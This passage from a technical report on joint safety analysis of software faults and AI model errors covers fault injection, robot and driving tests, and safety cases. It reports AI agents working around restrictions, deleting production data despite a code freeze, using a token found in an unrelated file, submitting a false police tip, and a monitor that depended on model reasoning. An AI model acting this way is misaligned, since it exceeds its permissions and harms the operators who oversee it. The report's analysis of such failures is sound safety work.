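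Anthropic calls most of the reported behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. The company is changing the training to make this less likely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that it has also stopped giving models live web access during internal evaluations.

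Permissions are harder to analyse when an agent keeps working towards its goal after a refusal. An engineer may test a restriction by confirming that it blocks a forbidden command, but with an agent, the engineer also has to ask what the model does next. If the fleet agent can't change a robot's speed limit, for example, it might try to clear the backlog by sending out a robot that is awaiting repairs.

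### Better models or better scaffolding

The following judgements ask whether one improvement would probably have prevented the harm if everything else had stayed the same.

| Case | Better model alone | Better scaffolding or infrastructure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes, if it had checked for the folder | Yes, if moves could not overwrite files |
| Replit | Yes, if it had obeyed the code freeze | Yes, if the freeze had removed its access |
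| DataTalks.Club | Yes, if it had checked what Terraform would delete | Yes, with deletion protection |
| PocketOS | Yes, if it had asked before deleting | Yes, with a narrow token or a delay |
| Serving bugs | Only in part, through recovery | Yes |
| Lost reasoning | Only in part, by reconstructing the reasons | Yes |
| Security tests | Yes, if it had stopped at signs of a real system | Yes, with proper isolation |
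| False police tip | Yes, if it had not submitted the form | Yes, if the test had blocked submissions |

In six of the eight cases, improving either the conventional software or the model would probably have been enough to prevent the harm. This is a reason to analyse the two together, because the harm required both a weakness in the conventional software and a model error.

Crane anticipated the objection that he should have used a better model and replied that he already had the industry's best. This was not quite right, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 eight days before the deletion. Newer models have done better in tests but are still not completely reliable. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's rate of destructive actions in one set of Claude Code tests at 18 to 25 per cent, compared with 40 to 48 per cent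 for Opus 4.6. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 security incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Both sets of tests put models in difficult situations, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

Some conventional protections work whatever the model does. A 48-hour deletion delay prevents immediate permanent loss whether the model makes a bad deletion once a year or once a day. Such protections allow a limited form of separate analysis. The infrastructure team can assume that the model may take any action its permissions allow and ensure that none of those actions causes unacceptable harm, without knowing how often the model makes mistakes.

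That analysis is valid only if the team counts every permission the agent can obtain. The PocketOS token was in an unrelated file, but the agent could read it, so the agent effectively had the token's permissions too. The approach is also unsuitable when the job requires dangerous permissions. If the fleet agent must be able to move robots, a list of permitted commands is not enough by itself to distinguish a useful movement from one that blocks an emergency exit.

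### Independence and the other conditions

Software faults and model errors were not independent when a fault changed what the model did. At PocketOS, a credential mismatch prompted the deletion, so a rate of destructive actions measured on a working system would have been too low. Claude's tendency to persist when restricted also makes such a measurement too low. The serving bugs and the lost reasoning affected the model more directly, by degrading its output or removing information it needed.

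The condition that combinations cause no extra harm failed most clearly at DataTalks.Club. A missing state file led to duplicates, which an agent then cleaned up through Terraform. The cleanup would have been harmless with a state file that listed only those duplicates, but with the old file it deleted the live platform. In the Gemini case, too, files were lost only because a folder was missing and the model continued without it.

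Several safeguards depended on the model's behaviour. Replit's freeze and Crane's written rules relied on the model to obey them. Grigorev's snapshots could be deleted by the command they were supposed to protect against. Anthropic's evaluations relied on the model's answers, which could look normal because the model had compensated for a fault. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident relied on the model's reasoning.

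The evidence on interface descriptions is less complete because most of these accounts don't include the original design documents. The clearest case is Railway's, where the interface specified who could delete a volume, but a valid token did not establish that anyone had decided to delete that particular volume. For the fleet agent, the description of a deletion command should therefore state who must approve it, which copies will survive and how long the deletion can be undone.

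## Testing combinations of faults and model errors

Crashes and deleted databases show that a fault and a model error can cause harm together, but not how often they will. More testing by the delivery robot's separate teams wouldn't measure how often either, because the camera team measures only how often the lens is dirty, P(F), and the detector team tests only with clean lenses. Neither team measures the detector's miss rate with a dirty lens, P(M|F).

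In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce a fault in a test and measure how often the model errs while the fault is present.

### Creating the fault on purpose

The robot's engineers can smear dust on the lens, send the robot towards a dummy and count how often the detector misses it, but they first have to decide what miss rate is acceptable. Suppose dirt affects only the detector, and the emergency stop still fails one time in a hundred. A miss rate of 1 per cent then adds 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one collision in ten million encounters, which is a tenth of the separate estimate and small enough to ignore.

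If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, the probability of n trials without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. About 300 trials without a miss therefore show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. More generally, n trials without a miss rule out rates above roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

Testing with naturally occurring dirt would take about 300,000 encounters, because the lens is dirty in only one in a thousand. The fleet has that many encounters in 30 days, but the robots would hit about 30 people in that time, and somebody would have to inspect the lenses to know which encounters to count.

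Injecting dirt would reveal the problem almost at once. The detector misses one person in five through a dirty lens, so the chance of 20 trials without a miss is about 1 per cent. All 300 trials would produce about 60 misses, giving an estimated miss rate between roughly 15 and 25 per cent.

If the same dirt also covers the range sensor, the emergency stop fails half the time, and the acceptable miss rate drops to 0.02 per cent. Demonstrating that rate would take about 15,000 trials without a miss. A more useful test is to put dirt on both sensors, as it settles in service, and count collisions with the dummy. About 30 of 300 trials would end in a collision. Multiplying this 10 per cent by the fraction of encounters that occur with a dirty lens, 0.001, gives the true rate of one collision in 10,000 encounters.

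The engineers still need field inspections to estimate P(F), because they chose how often to inject the fault in the trials. The trials must also differ from each other, since sending the robot past the same smudge towards the same dummy 300 times gives an amount of evidence closer to that of one trial than of 300 different ones.

### A two-by-two test

Lighting matters as well. Suppose the detector's misses per 100,000 encounters are as follows:

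| | Bright corridor | Dim corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 5 | 15 |
| Dirty lens | 5,000 | 35,000 |

Dim light adds 10 misses when the lens is clean, and dirt adds 4,995 when the light is bright. Adding both to the original 5 predicts 5,010 misses for a dirty lens in a dim corridor, but the true number is 35,000, about seven times as many. Multiplying the effects also gives too low a number. Dim light triples the misses on a clean lens, and tripling the 5,000 misses for a dirty lens in bright light gives 15,000.

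If half of all encounters take place in dim corridors, the average is 10 misses per 100,000 encounters with a clean lens and 20,000 with a dirty one, the same rates of 0.0001 and 0.2 as before. Testers who dirtied the lens only in bright corridors would measure a miss rate of 5 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

Measuring the clean-lens rates accurately would take hundreds of thousands of trials, but the engineers can find the interaction with far fewer. With 300 trials in each of the other three cells, they would expect no misses for a clean lens in dim light, about 15 for a dirty lens in bright light and about 105 for a dirty lens in dim light. The first two results would make it unlikely that the separate effects of dim light and a dirty lens add up to more than 10 per cent, whereas the miss rate with both is 35 per cent.

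Published experiments contain similar interactions. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, ran driving software on an embedded computer while a simulator supplied the traffic and the camera pictures. This arrangement, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, includes timing effects that a pure simulation can miss. They discarded some of the pictures and recorded how often the car completed its manoeuvre:

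| Pictures dropped | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

The additional dropped pictures lowered performance by 5 percentage points when the car was following another vehicle and by 42 when it was overtaking. A camera team that tested only the first manoeuvre could reasonably have classed the fault as minor.

A mechanical fault can also interact with a learned policy. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) increased the friction in robot joints. The robot could still physically do its tasks, but it succeeded much less often because its movements no longer matched the model's commands. A mechanical engineer who checked only whether the joints could still reach every position would have approved them.

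Tao and colleagues used a design suitable for two sensors. They replayed each simulated route with a camera fault, with a LiDAR fault and with both. A fault-free run of the same route completes the two-by-two table.

### When there are too many combinations

The robot's engineers had reduced 5,000 pairs of faults and model errors to 60. At 300 trials per pair and one minute per trial, testing the 60 pairs would take 300 hours, which is feasible. But if they also test two values for each of ten conditions, such as lighting, floor and battery charge, every pair has 1,024 variants.

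If random injection draws combinations at the frequencies found in service, the results give an unbiased estimate of the average risk. But it can easily miss rare dangers. If one combination in a thousand is dangerous, 300 random draws have only a 26 per cent chance of including a dangerous one.

Pairwise coverage chooses tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

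| Test | Lens | Light | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Bright | Good |
| 2 | Clean | Dim | Worn |
| 3 | Dirty | Bright | Worn |
| 4 | Dirty | Dim | Good |

For ten conditions with two values each, six tests are enough to cover every pair of values. With a learned component, each test must consist of several hundred trials, because a single success is weak evidence of a low error rate. A bad result also needs further work to find the cause, since each test contains 45 pairs. The four tests above never combine a dirty lens, dim light and worn brakes, so they could miss a danger that requires all three.

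Guided search uses the results so far to choose the next test. It needs a measure that changes before anything goes wrong, such as the distance at which the robot detects a person minus the distance it needs to stop. This margin is normally 2 metres. Worn brakes reduce it to 1 metre, late detection reduces it to 0.5 metres, and both together reduce it to minus 0.5 metres, which means a collision. If the search recorded only collisions, the first three cases would all give the same result, but the margin shows that worn brakes and late detection each bring the robot closer to a collision.

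### DriveFI

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) presented DriveFI, an early guided search for driving systems, in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They defined the margin as the distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path minus the car's stopping distance. They called a fault critical if it reduced a positive margin to zero or below.

Simulating a single fault took nine minutes. To avoid simulating them all, DriveFI predicted their effects with a Bayesian network, which linked variables such as detected objects, throttle commands and speed across three successive moments. The search had four steps:

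1. Record a simulated drive without faults.
2. At each moment, set one variable in the network to a wrong value, such as full throttle.
3. Infer the car's most likely speed and position at the next moment, and calculate its stopping distance.
4. If the margin has disappeared, simulate the drive with that fault to check the prediction.

Combining 41 types of fault with 2,400 moments in a driving scenario gave 98,400 possible faults. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days. DriveFI searched three scenarios in less than four hours and found 561 faults that it predicted to be critical. Simulating those took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them caused a hazard.

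All 460 belonged to 68 of the 7,200 moments. One scenario had no critical faults because no other vehicle was in the car's lane. In another, the car was vulnerable when its software first registered a pedestrian and when it began to brake. Whether the same wrong throttle command caused a collision could therefore depend on when it occurred.

About 5,000 random injections over several weeks had produced no hazards. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the guided search, because 2,400 of the random experiments flipped bits in the graphics processor, where most errors disappeared before they reached the controls, whereas DriveFI overwrote important values directly.

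DriveFI could corrupt a throttle command or delete an obstacle from the software's list, but its guided search introduced only one such change at a time. It therefore found dangerous combinations of a fault and a traffic situation. It didn't measure how often a conventional fault causes a model error, because the experimenters inserted any errors in the model's output themselves.

### Searches since DriveFI

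In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) corrupted the sensor data instead, so the learned components in Baidu's Apollo made their own errors. Their tool, FADE, ran every scenario with and without the fault and counted a violation only if the car had behaved safely without the fault. A genetic algorithm kept the four fault settings that most increased the risk of collision or moved the car furthest from its fault-free path. It then recombined and altered these settings until the same four had remained the best for three generations.

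A misaligned LiDAR caused an average of about 95 violations in 100 scenarios, while a misaligned camera caused fewer than one. Apollo could use LiDAR data to correct the camera's error, but could not use camera data to correct the LiDAR's. Some faults were dangerous only in particular places. When the camera's colours shifted towards red, the software mistook green traffic lights for red, and when they had a yellow tint, it mistook yellow lights for green.

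FADE also tested faults with a common cause, such as sleet on both sensors. Tian and colleagues tried to reproduce violations from the simulation on a real vehicle, and succeeded with more than 60 per cent of them.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the neural network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. They searched for the most damaging bits to flip and the most dangerous moment to flip them. They flipped two bits at a time, because common error-correcting memory can't repair such errors. They picked the 100 weights with the most influence on the predicted path and kept the flips that distorted it most. They chose the moment using rules from an STPA analysis, for example when the car was already close to the vehicle ahead and gaining on it.

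The share of simulated drives in which the car then followed too closely was:

| | Random moment | Chosen moment |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chosen bits | 31.0% | 42.25% |

Choosing the timing made no difference when the bits were random, but added 11 percentage points when the bits were also chosen. A team that had tested timing only with random bits would have concluded that timing didn't matter.

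The 42 per cent isn't the probability that a chance bit flip will cause a hazard. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern driver assistance system has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, and a cosmic ray would almost always hit a less damaging pair. The difference between chosen and random flips is even greater in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where three chosen flips cut a robot model's success in simulation from 88 per cent to zero, while 300 random flips were harmless. Random injection is better for studying accidental bit flips, while guided search shows what an attacker could do or which weights most need protection.

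### Injecting faults into an agent's tools

Language-model agents are easy to test this way because a small program between the agent and its tools can change any reply the tools send. The idea comes from chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to Netflix's practice of deliberately causing failures in its running services.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built such a program for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The program could return an error, or delay, withhold or alter a reply. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and changes in public MCP software. They then ran 25 tasks with two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss and three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs. One third of the runs used the program without introducing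 any faults, to check that the program itself didn't affect the results.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models one fault per task: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible but wrong value. The first three produced an error message, while the wrong value came without warning. To judge recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of each run with the state the same model reached without a fault.

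| Experiment | Measure | Without fault | With fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues, mixed faults | Average task score out of 10 | 8.08 | 3.23 |
| Kraishan, missing tool | Runs ending in the reference state | 63.3% | 39.9% |
| Kraishan, explicit error | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem | 26.8% | 91.3% |
| Kraishan, wrong value | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem | 26.8% | 58.8% |

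In tests by Iannillo and colleagues, between 88 and 97 per cent of runs with faults finished, depending on the model and framework, so a dashboard that counted completed tasks would have shown little of the damage. The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one. In 55 of the 450 runs set up to inject faults, no fault occurred, sometimes because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increases the drop in the score from 60 to 67 per cent.

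The fault-free column is essential because the models' choices vary even without a fault. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. An engineer who expected 100 per cent would blame the fault for failures that happen without it. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, while the effects of the other three faults stayed within the normal variation.

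Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before acting, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed fewer faults but changed their plans more often, and recovered about as well. An instruction to check every result didn't improve detection.

Fault injection can also test a remedy. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded an agent's run with working tools and replayed it with one reply altered, using the recorded replies until the agent took a different course. They could then repeat the fault with a safeguard switched on. For the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised success after timeouts from as low as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. With out-of-date data, success stayed at three or four cases in ten whatever the safeguard, since a retry fetches the same old data. Training on injected errors can also help. Kraishan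 cites PALADIN, a study in which it raised recovery from 23.75 to 89.86 per cent.

It is harder to establish why an agent failed. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults such as an airline tool that reports a successful booking change without making it. An agent can detect this fault by reading the booking again. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs, and in these the agent could have used it to avoid the mistake. In the other 27, having the scaffolding automatically read the booking back after every change would probably help more.

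Applying the fault rate to each tool call, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does, makes long tasks look more fragile even if the agent handles each fault equally well. At a rate of 10 per cent, a task with ten calls has a 65 per cent chance of at least one fault.

### Limits of injected faults

An injected fault may differ from the real one. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) offer 94 routines for corrupting camera, LiDAR and radar data. Nine of the routines combine causes, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. The researchers place such combinations where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 meet, which is where separate teams are most likely to leave a gap. But they haven't calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, and they advise treating results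 as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. The robot's engineers could calibrate their own test by collecting dirty lenses from robots in service and matching the injected blur to the blur those lenses produce.

The faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected came from real reports, but 91 per cent of them were permanent, because people tend to report problems that persist. The drop from 8.08 to 3.23 under this mix, which they call a stress profile, therefore doesn't predict how an agent will perform in normal operation.

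A simulator can misrepresent the same conditions as the model's training data. If the robot's developers train the detector on evenly blurred pictures and the simulator also represents dirt as even blur, the detector may pass every test and still miss people behind a real smudge. A simulator that ignores how dark clothing absorbs the range sensor's light will never show the emergency stop failing for that reason. Tests on a real vehicle, like those of Tian and colleagues, can expose a simulation's false alarms, but they can't reveal the dangers it missed if the testers only repeat what the simulation found.

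Engineers also cannot inject a fault that nobody has thought of. Abboush (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, notes that engineers normally choose the type, place and time of each fault by hand, and uses language models to derive tests from written safety requirements instead. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that their generator cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. Such tools make it practical to test more combinations, but they are unlikely to produce a test with a dirty lens if the requirements never mention dirt. If field data show that robots in service miss noticeably more people than the tested combinations predict, the tests probably omit an important combination.

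Test results also become unreliable when the model changes. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on a newer version of OpenPilot with a redesigned network. Faults chosen to cause acceleration had made the old version follow too closely in 60 per cent of drives and leave its lane in 32.5 per cent. The new version followed too closely in 35 per cent and left its lane in 50 per cent, although it was tested in only two of the four original driving scenarios. One hazard had become rarer and the other more common, so neither old figure was a safe substitute for a new test. Similarly, an update to the robot's detector could halve its misses on clean lenses but double them on dirty ones, and the detector team would see only the improvement in its usual tests.

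## Writing and maintaining the joint safety argument

The delivery robot's engineers have to decide which of its 12 interfaces need combination tests, and write down their reasons so that somebody else can check them.

### Three possible decisions for an interface

For each interface, the engineers can work through three steps:

1. Ask whether a fault on one side could change how the other side behaves or weaken a safeguard against its errors. If it couldn't, or if all such faults together are too rare to matter, keep the analyses separate.
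2. Otherwise, look for a condition under which both teams' results hold, and for a monitor that detects a breach early enough for a working fallback. If both exist, keep the analyses separate under that contract.
3. If either is missing or uncertain, analyse the interface jointly.

| Decision | Example from the robot | Evidence needed | What an assessor should ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | The charger, which has power only at the dock | A map of data, power, timing, heat and dirt that shows no route between the two sides, or an upper limit on how often the faults occur | The total probability of all discarded faults, and a random sample of discarded pairs |
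| Separate under a monitored contract | The camera may deliver no picture older than 0.2 seconds | Detector tests with pictures of exactly that age, and tests of the monitor and fallback with older ones | The record of a test in which somebody broke the contract on purpose |
| Joint | Dirt on the lens | The frequency of dirt, and the collision rate with dirt on every part that it reaches in service | The raw counts, and a comparison of the test dirt with real dirt |

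Software can easily check a picture's age using a shared clock, but dirt is harder to monitor. With the range sensor next to the camera, a monitor would have to detect at least 91 per cent of the smudges that hide a person to keep the robot below one collision in 100,000 encounters. A monitor that detects 95 per cent of all dirty lenses might detect fewer than 91 per cent of those smudges, so the engineers need joint tests before they can rely on it.

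These steps are a practical reading of the four conditions, not an established standard. They make joint analysis the default when nobody knows the answer, because a team that knows little about an interface has little reason to trust a separate analysis.

### A weak safety case for the robot

Suppose the robot's safety case contains two arguments that it rarely drives into people. The detector team argues that missed detections lead to at most one collision in a million encounters, and its test results confirm this. The camera team argues that every fault on its list either triggers the self-test or leaves the robot able to brake when the detector reports somebody, and bench tests confirm this.

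Both arguments are sound, yet the robot collides once in 10,000 encounters. Neither team has made a claim about what the detector outputs when the lens is dirty.

In their safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) require a side claim to justify each split of a claim into smaller ones, which would expose this gap. Here the side claim would be that no fault on the camera team's list changes the detector's miss rate or the emergency stop's failure rate. Anyone who looked for evidence of that would soon think of dirt. But Bloomfield and colleagues admit that authors often omit side claims to keep an outline short, and say that a real safety case would need them.

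### A stronger version

Now suppose the engineers have moved the range sensor away from the camera. Their new argument for this interface might read as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the office corridors, at up to 1 metre per second, missed people lead to at most one collision in 100,000 encounters |
| Argument | In every encounter the lens is either clean or dirty. Each case has a collision rate that covers the detector and the emergency stop together, and the two rates add up to the total |
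| Evidence for a clean lens | The detector misses 0.0001 of people and the stop fails in 0.01 of tests, which gives 0.000001 collisions per encounter |
| Evidence for a dirty lens | Of 20,000 lenses inspected at random times in service, 20 were dirty. In 1,500 trials with a dusty robot, it hit the dummy three times. Together these give 0.000002 |
| Side claim | No other fault at this interface changes these rates, because the robot stops when pictures are missing, frozen or late. Fault-injection tests support this |
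| Remaining doubt | Dark clothing may hide a person from both sensors even when the lens is clean |

The total is 0.000003, well below the limit of 0.00001, but it is uncertain because the samples are small. If dirt and collisions when dirt is present are both as frequent as their upper 95 per cent confidence limits, the total is about 0.0000085, which is still acceptable. Worn brakes need a separate argument, and the robot's overall collision rate has to include the result of that argument.

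The entry on dark clothing is what Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater, a reason why a claim might not hold. Their method records defeaters in the safety case and adds claims and evidence as people resolve them. This defeater matters because the clean-lens figure multiplies two averages. The claim is false if the stop fails in more than about 8 per cent of encounters where the detector misses somebody through a clean lens.

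The engineers can use ordinary service to check whether the emergency stop works when the detector misses someone. At 10,000 encounters a day, the detector misses about one person a day through a clean lens, and the stop should then act without a report from the detector. If it works in 36 such encounters in a row, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 8 per cent of such encounters.

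### An AI function that counted as not safety-relevant

A safety case can also miss an interaction if a rating excludes one of the interacting parts before anyone writes the argument. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) describe such a case in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Their example is a driver assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception module decides whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, it may offer hands-free driving on a road that the feature can't handle.

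ISO 26262 rates such an event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the possible injuries as severe but probably survivable, exposure as low and the event as normally controllable. Together these give a rating of QM ("quality management"), which requires no special safety measures. In their worksheet, they also marked the event "not safety relevant", reasoning that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only on suitable roads.

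They then analysed the same event under ISO 21448, using the same severity and controllability scores. This standard requires a closer look at the remaining risk whenever both scores are above zero, however rare the situation, so they brought the hazard back into the analysis.

The QM rating was also fragile, because in the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, one step up in either exposure or difficulty of control would have produced a safety rating. That step could plausibly be justified if the driver's hands are off the wheel because the car has indicated that it can steer. The perception module's rating therefore depends on the driver's ability to control the car, a safeguard that the module's own error weakens.

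Abbaspour and colleagues then derive nine example requirements for the module, several of which add sensor faults to the learned component's specification. For instance, if the GPS, camera or radar delivers no valid data for 200 milliseconds, the software must change how much weight it gives each sensor.

The requirements still leave a gap between the GPS errors the module must tolerate and those the checks must detect. The module must remain accurate with GPS errors of up to 5 metres, but the periodic check reacts only above 10 metres. A separate drift alarm reacts only to a change of more than 3 metres within 30 seconds. If the GPS position slowly drifts 7 metres, no requirement guarantees the module's accuracy and neither check has to react. Seven metres is about two lanes, enough to matter when the hazard is confusing two neighbouring roads. The module's confidence score might drop and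 reveal the problem, but a wrong position can look normal.

The paper presents its list as an incomplete proof of concept. It uses "holistic" to mean applying several standards to the same component. It doesn't systematically combine faults with model errors, and it assumes that the remaining risk is too high without measuring it.

### One safety case for the whole vehicle

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a single safety case. According to the scope of the third edition (UL, 2023), that case must address misleading sensor data, flawed training data, and defects in hardware and software. Different subsystems may still follow different standards. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, describes UL 4600 as an umbrella framework for ISO 26262 and other standards.

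The scope lets a team exclude a difficult condition from the vehicle's intended use, but the team must then argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. This rule is particularly useful for combinations. In UL's example, a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow still needs a safe response to snow that nobody forecast. Under the same rule, if the robot's detector team assumed a clean lens, it would have to explain what happens when the lens gets dirty.

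The standard also covers maintenance workers' contribution to safety, so the safety case would have to mention the person who cleans the lens. It does not cover how to ensure that this person does the job properly. Human supervision of the driving was the safeguard that failed in Tempe, and its effectiveness is also out of scope.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that car makers tend to assess hazards one at a time and consider a vehicle safe if each risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to examine how the risks of unrelated hazards are connected. UL 4600 instead bases the safety judgement on the vehicle's overall risk and highly recommends adding up the individual risks. But the sum leaves out the risk from any combination of hazards that nobody listed.

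How much the standard helps with combinations therefore depends on the people who use it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as "explicitly non-prescriptive" about design processes and safety methods. The standard contains long lists of prompts for things teams may have forgotten, but its published scope gives no procedure for pairing an item on one list with an item on another. UL also says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk.

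### From the system's hazards to the model's requirements

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that also covers general-purpose models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and "integrated" means that the social, ethical and technical arguments support each other. An ethical argument rests on an argument about the whole system, which rests on arguments about the individual AI models. The system argument uses the SACE guidance, and the argument for a model with a specific purpose uses AMLAS.

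The links between these levels work well when a hazard has to shape a model's training. In one example, a model recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can cause serious harm. The first version recommended such changes in 35 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for clinicians. After the developers added a penalty for large changes and altered the model's inputs, the figure fell to 8 per cent. A joint analysis would also cover what the model recommends when a blood-pressure sensor reads too low, which the example doesn't.

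Another example includes a trade-off that can violate the condition on safeguards. A monitor on a drone limits the commands that an AI component sends to the propellers. Habli and colleagues point out that such a monitor may make the requirements on the model "less onerous". Relaxing the requirements is reasonable only if the monitor still works when the model fails. The structure attaches a separate confidence argument to the claim that the team has identified all hazardous scenarios, and an assessor could raise this question there by asking for the combinations.

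Later work from the same group suggests that general-purpose models will remain difficult to assure. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn that these models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific context.

### Whether integrated safety cases find more hazards

There is little evidence on how integrated safety cases compare with separate ones. Nobody appears to have published a study in which one group wrote an integrated case, another wrote separate cases for the same system, and both counted the hazards they found. Abbaspour and colleagues come close, but their two analyses described the same event and differed only in whether it needed further work. Mylius argues that a systematic method gives better information about risk than an unstructured one, but does not measure the difference.

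Evidence for safety cases of any kind is limited. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found no robust proof that safety cases work as a method of regulation, and that industries have adopted them mostly because they seem sensible. They also mention the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which highlighted the danger of a safety case becoming a paper exercise. An integrated case may be more prone to this because it is longer and harder to read. Habli and colleagues call for case studies on real AI systems.

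A fair trial would be relatively easy to set up. Researchers could take a system with, say, ten known interactions, give its documents to several teams, and record how many of the interactions each team found and how many hours it spent.

### Reasons to keep separate teams

The best reason to keep the teams separate is that they can review each other's work independently. Engineers who have spent months on an argument tend to overlook its gaps, and a merged team can agree on a mistake as easily as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, who made the same mistakes without consulting each other. If camera and detector engineers decide together that dirt looks like an even blur, there is no separate team to question that assumption.

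Separate teams also make it clear who is responsible for what. Somebody has to approve the brakes, and that person should understand them. Merging the two departments would be far more disruptive than having them meet to discuss 60 pairs of faults and model errors.

These reasons for having separate teams do not rule out joint analysis of a few interfaces. Each team can keep its own methods and reviewers. The person responsible for an interface brings the two teams together for the pairs that need joint analysis, and somebody outside both teams reviews the result.

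That reviewer needs to check more than the paperwork. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the assessor's job as primarily an audit of completeness and traceability. The robot's weak safety case might well pass such an audit, because every hazard on its lists is linked to evidence. A better test is to pick a fault from one list and a model error from the other and ask where the safety case addresses the two together.

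### Changes that reopen the analysis

Abbaspour and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval for any modified AI system before it returns to service. This requirement is too narrow for a joint argument, because a change anywhere near the interface can make the old results wrong.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All tests with injected faults, not only the usual accuracy tests |
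| New camera, or a sensor in a new place | The frequency of each fault, what it does to the pictures, and which safeguards it also affects |
| Changed permissions, such as a higher speed limit | The severity of every model error, and the time left for monitors and fallbacks |
| Changed threshold or software rule | The tests of any rule that depends on how the model's errors are distributed |
| Changed surroundings, such as building work | The frequency of dirt and any other fault that the surroundings cause |

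For example, an update that halves the detector's misses when the lens is clean but doubles them when it is dirty would raise the collision rate from 0.000003 to 0.0000045. Habli and colleagues report a similar reversal among image classifiers, where different models were most accurate at different levels of haze in the pictures.

No engineer approves building work in the corridor, so the team needs some other way to notice it. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which Fratrik and Nneji (2020) describe as, among other things, a check on whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. For the robot, a good indicator is the share of lenses that cleaners find dirty. The claim holds until that share reaches about 4.5 in 1,000, so an alarm at 2 in 1,000 would leave time to act.

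Standards also align imperfectly on change control. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) found that the first edition of UL 4600 mapped only partially to the ISO 26262 clauses on change management and hardware.

### Records that cross the interface

To trace an incident, investigators need to know what one side sent and what the other received. If the robot stores only the detector's reports, nobody can tell afterwards whether the picture was blurred, old or perfectly clear. For every collision and emergency stop, it should keep:

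- the pictures as the detector received them, with the times of capture and arrival on a shared clock
- the detector's scores before any threshold, and the version of the model
- the rule that the braking software applied, and the command it sent
- the state of the monitors, the range sensor and the brakes
- the current speed limit and other permissions, and the date of the last cleaning

A language-model agent needs an equivalent log, which should contain the full prompt, each command, the tool's original reply, and the version of that reply that the scaffolding passed to the model. It should also identify the credential the agent used. Such logs can contain personal data, so the company has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

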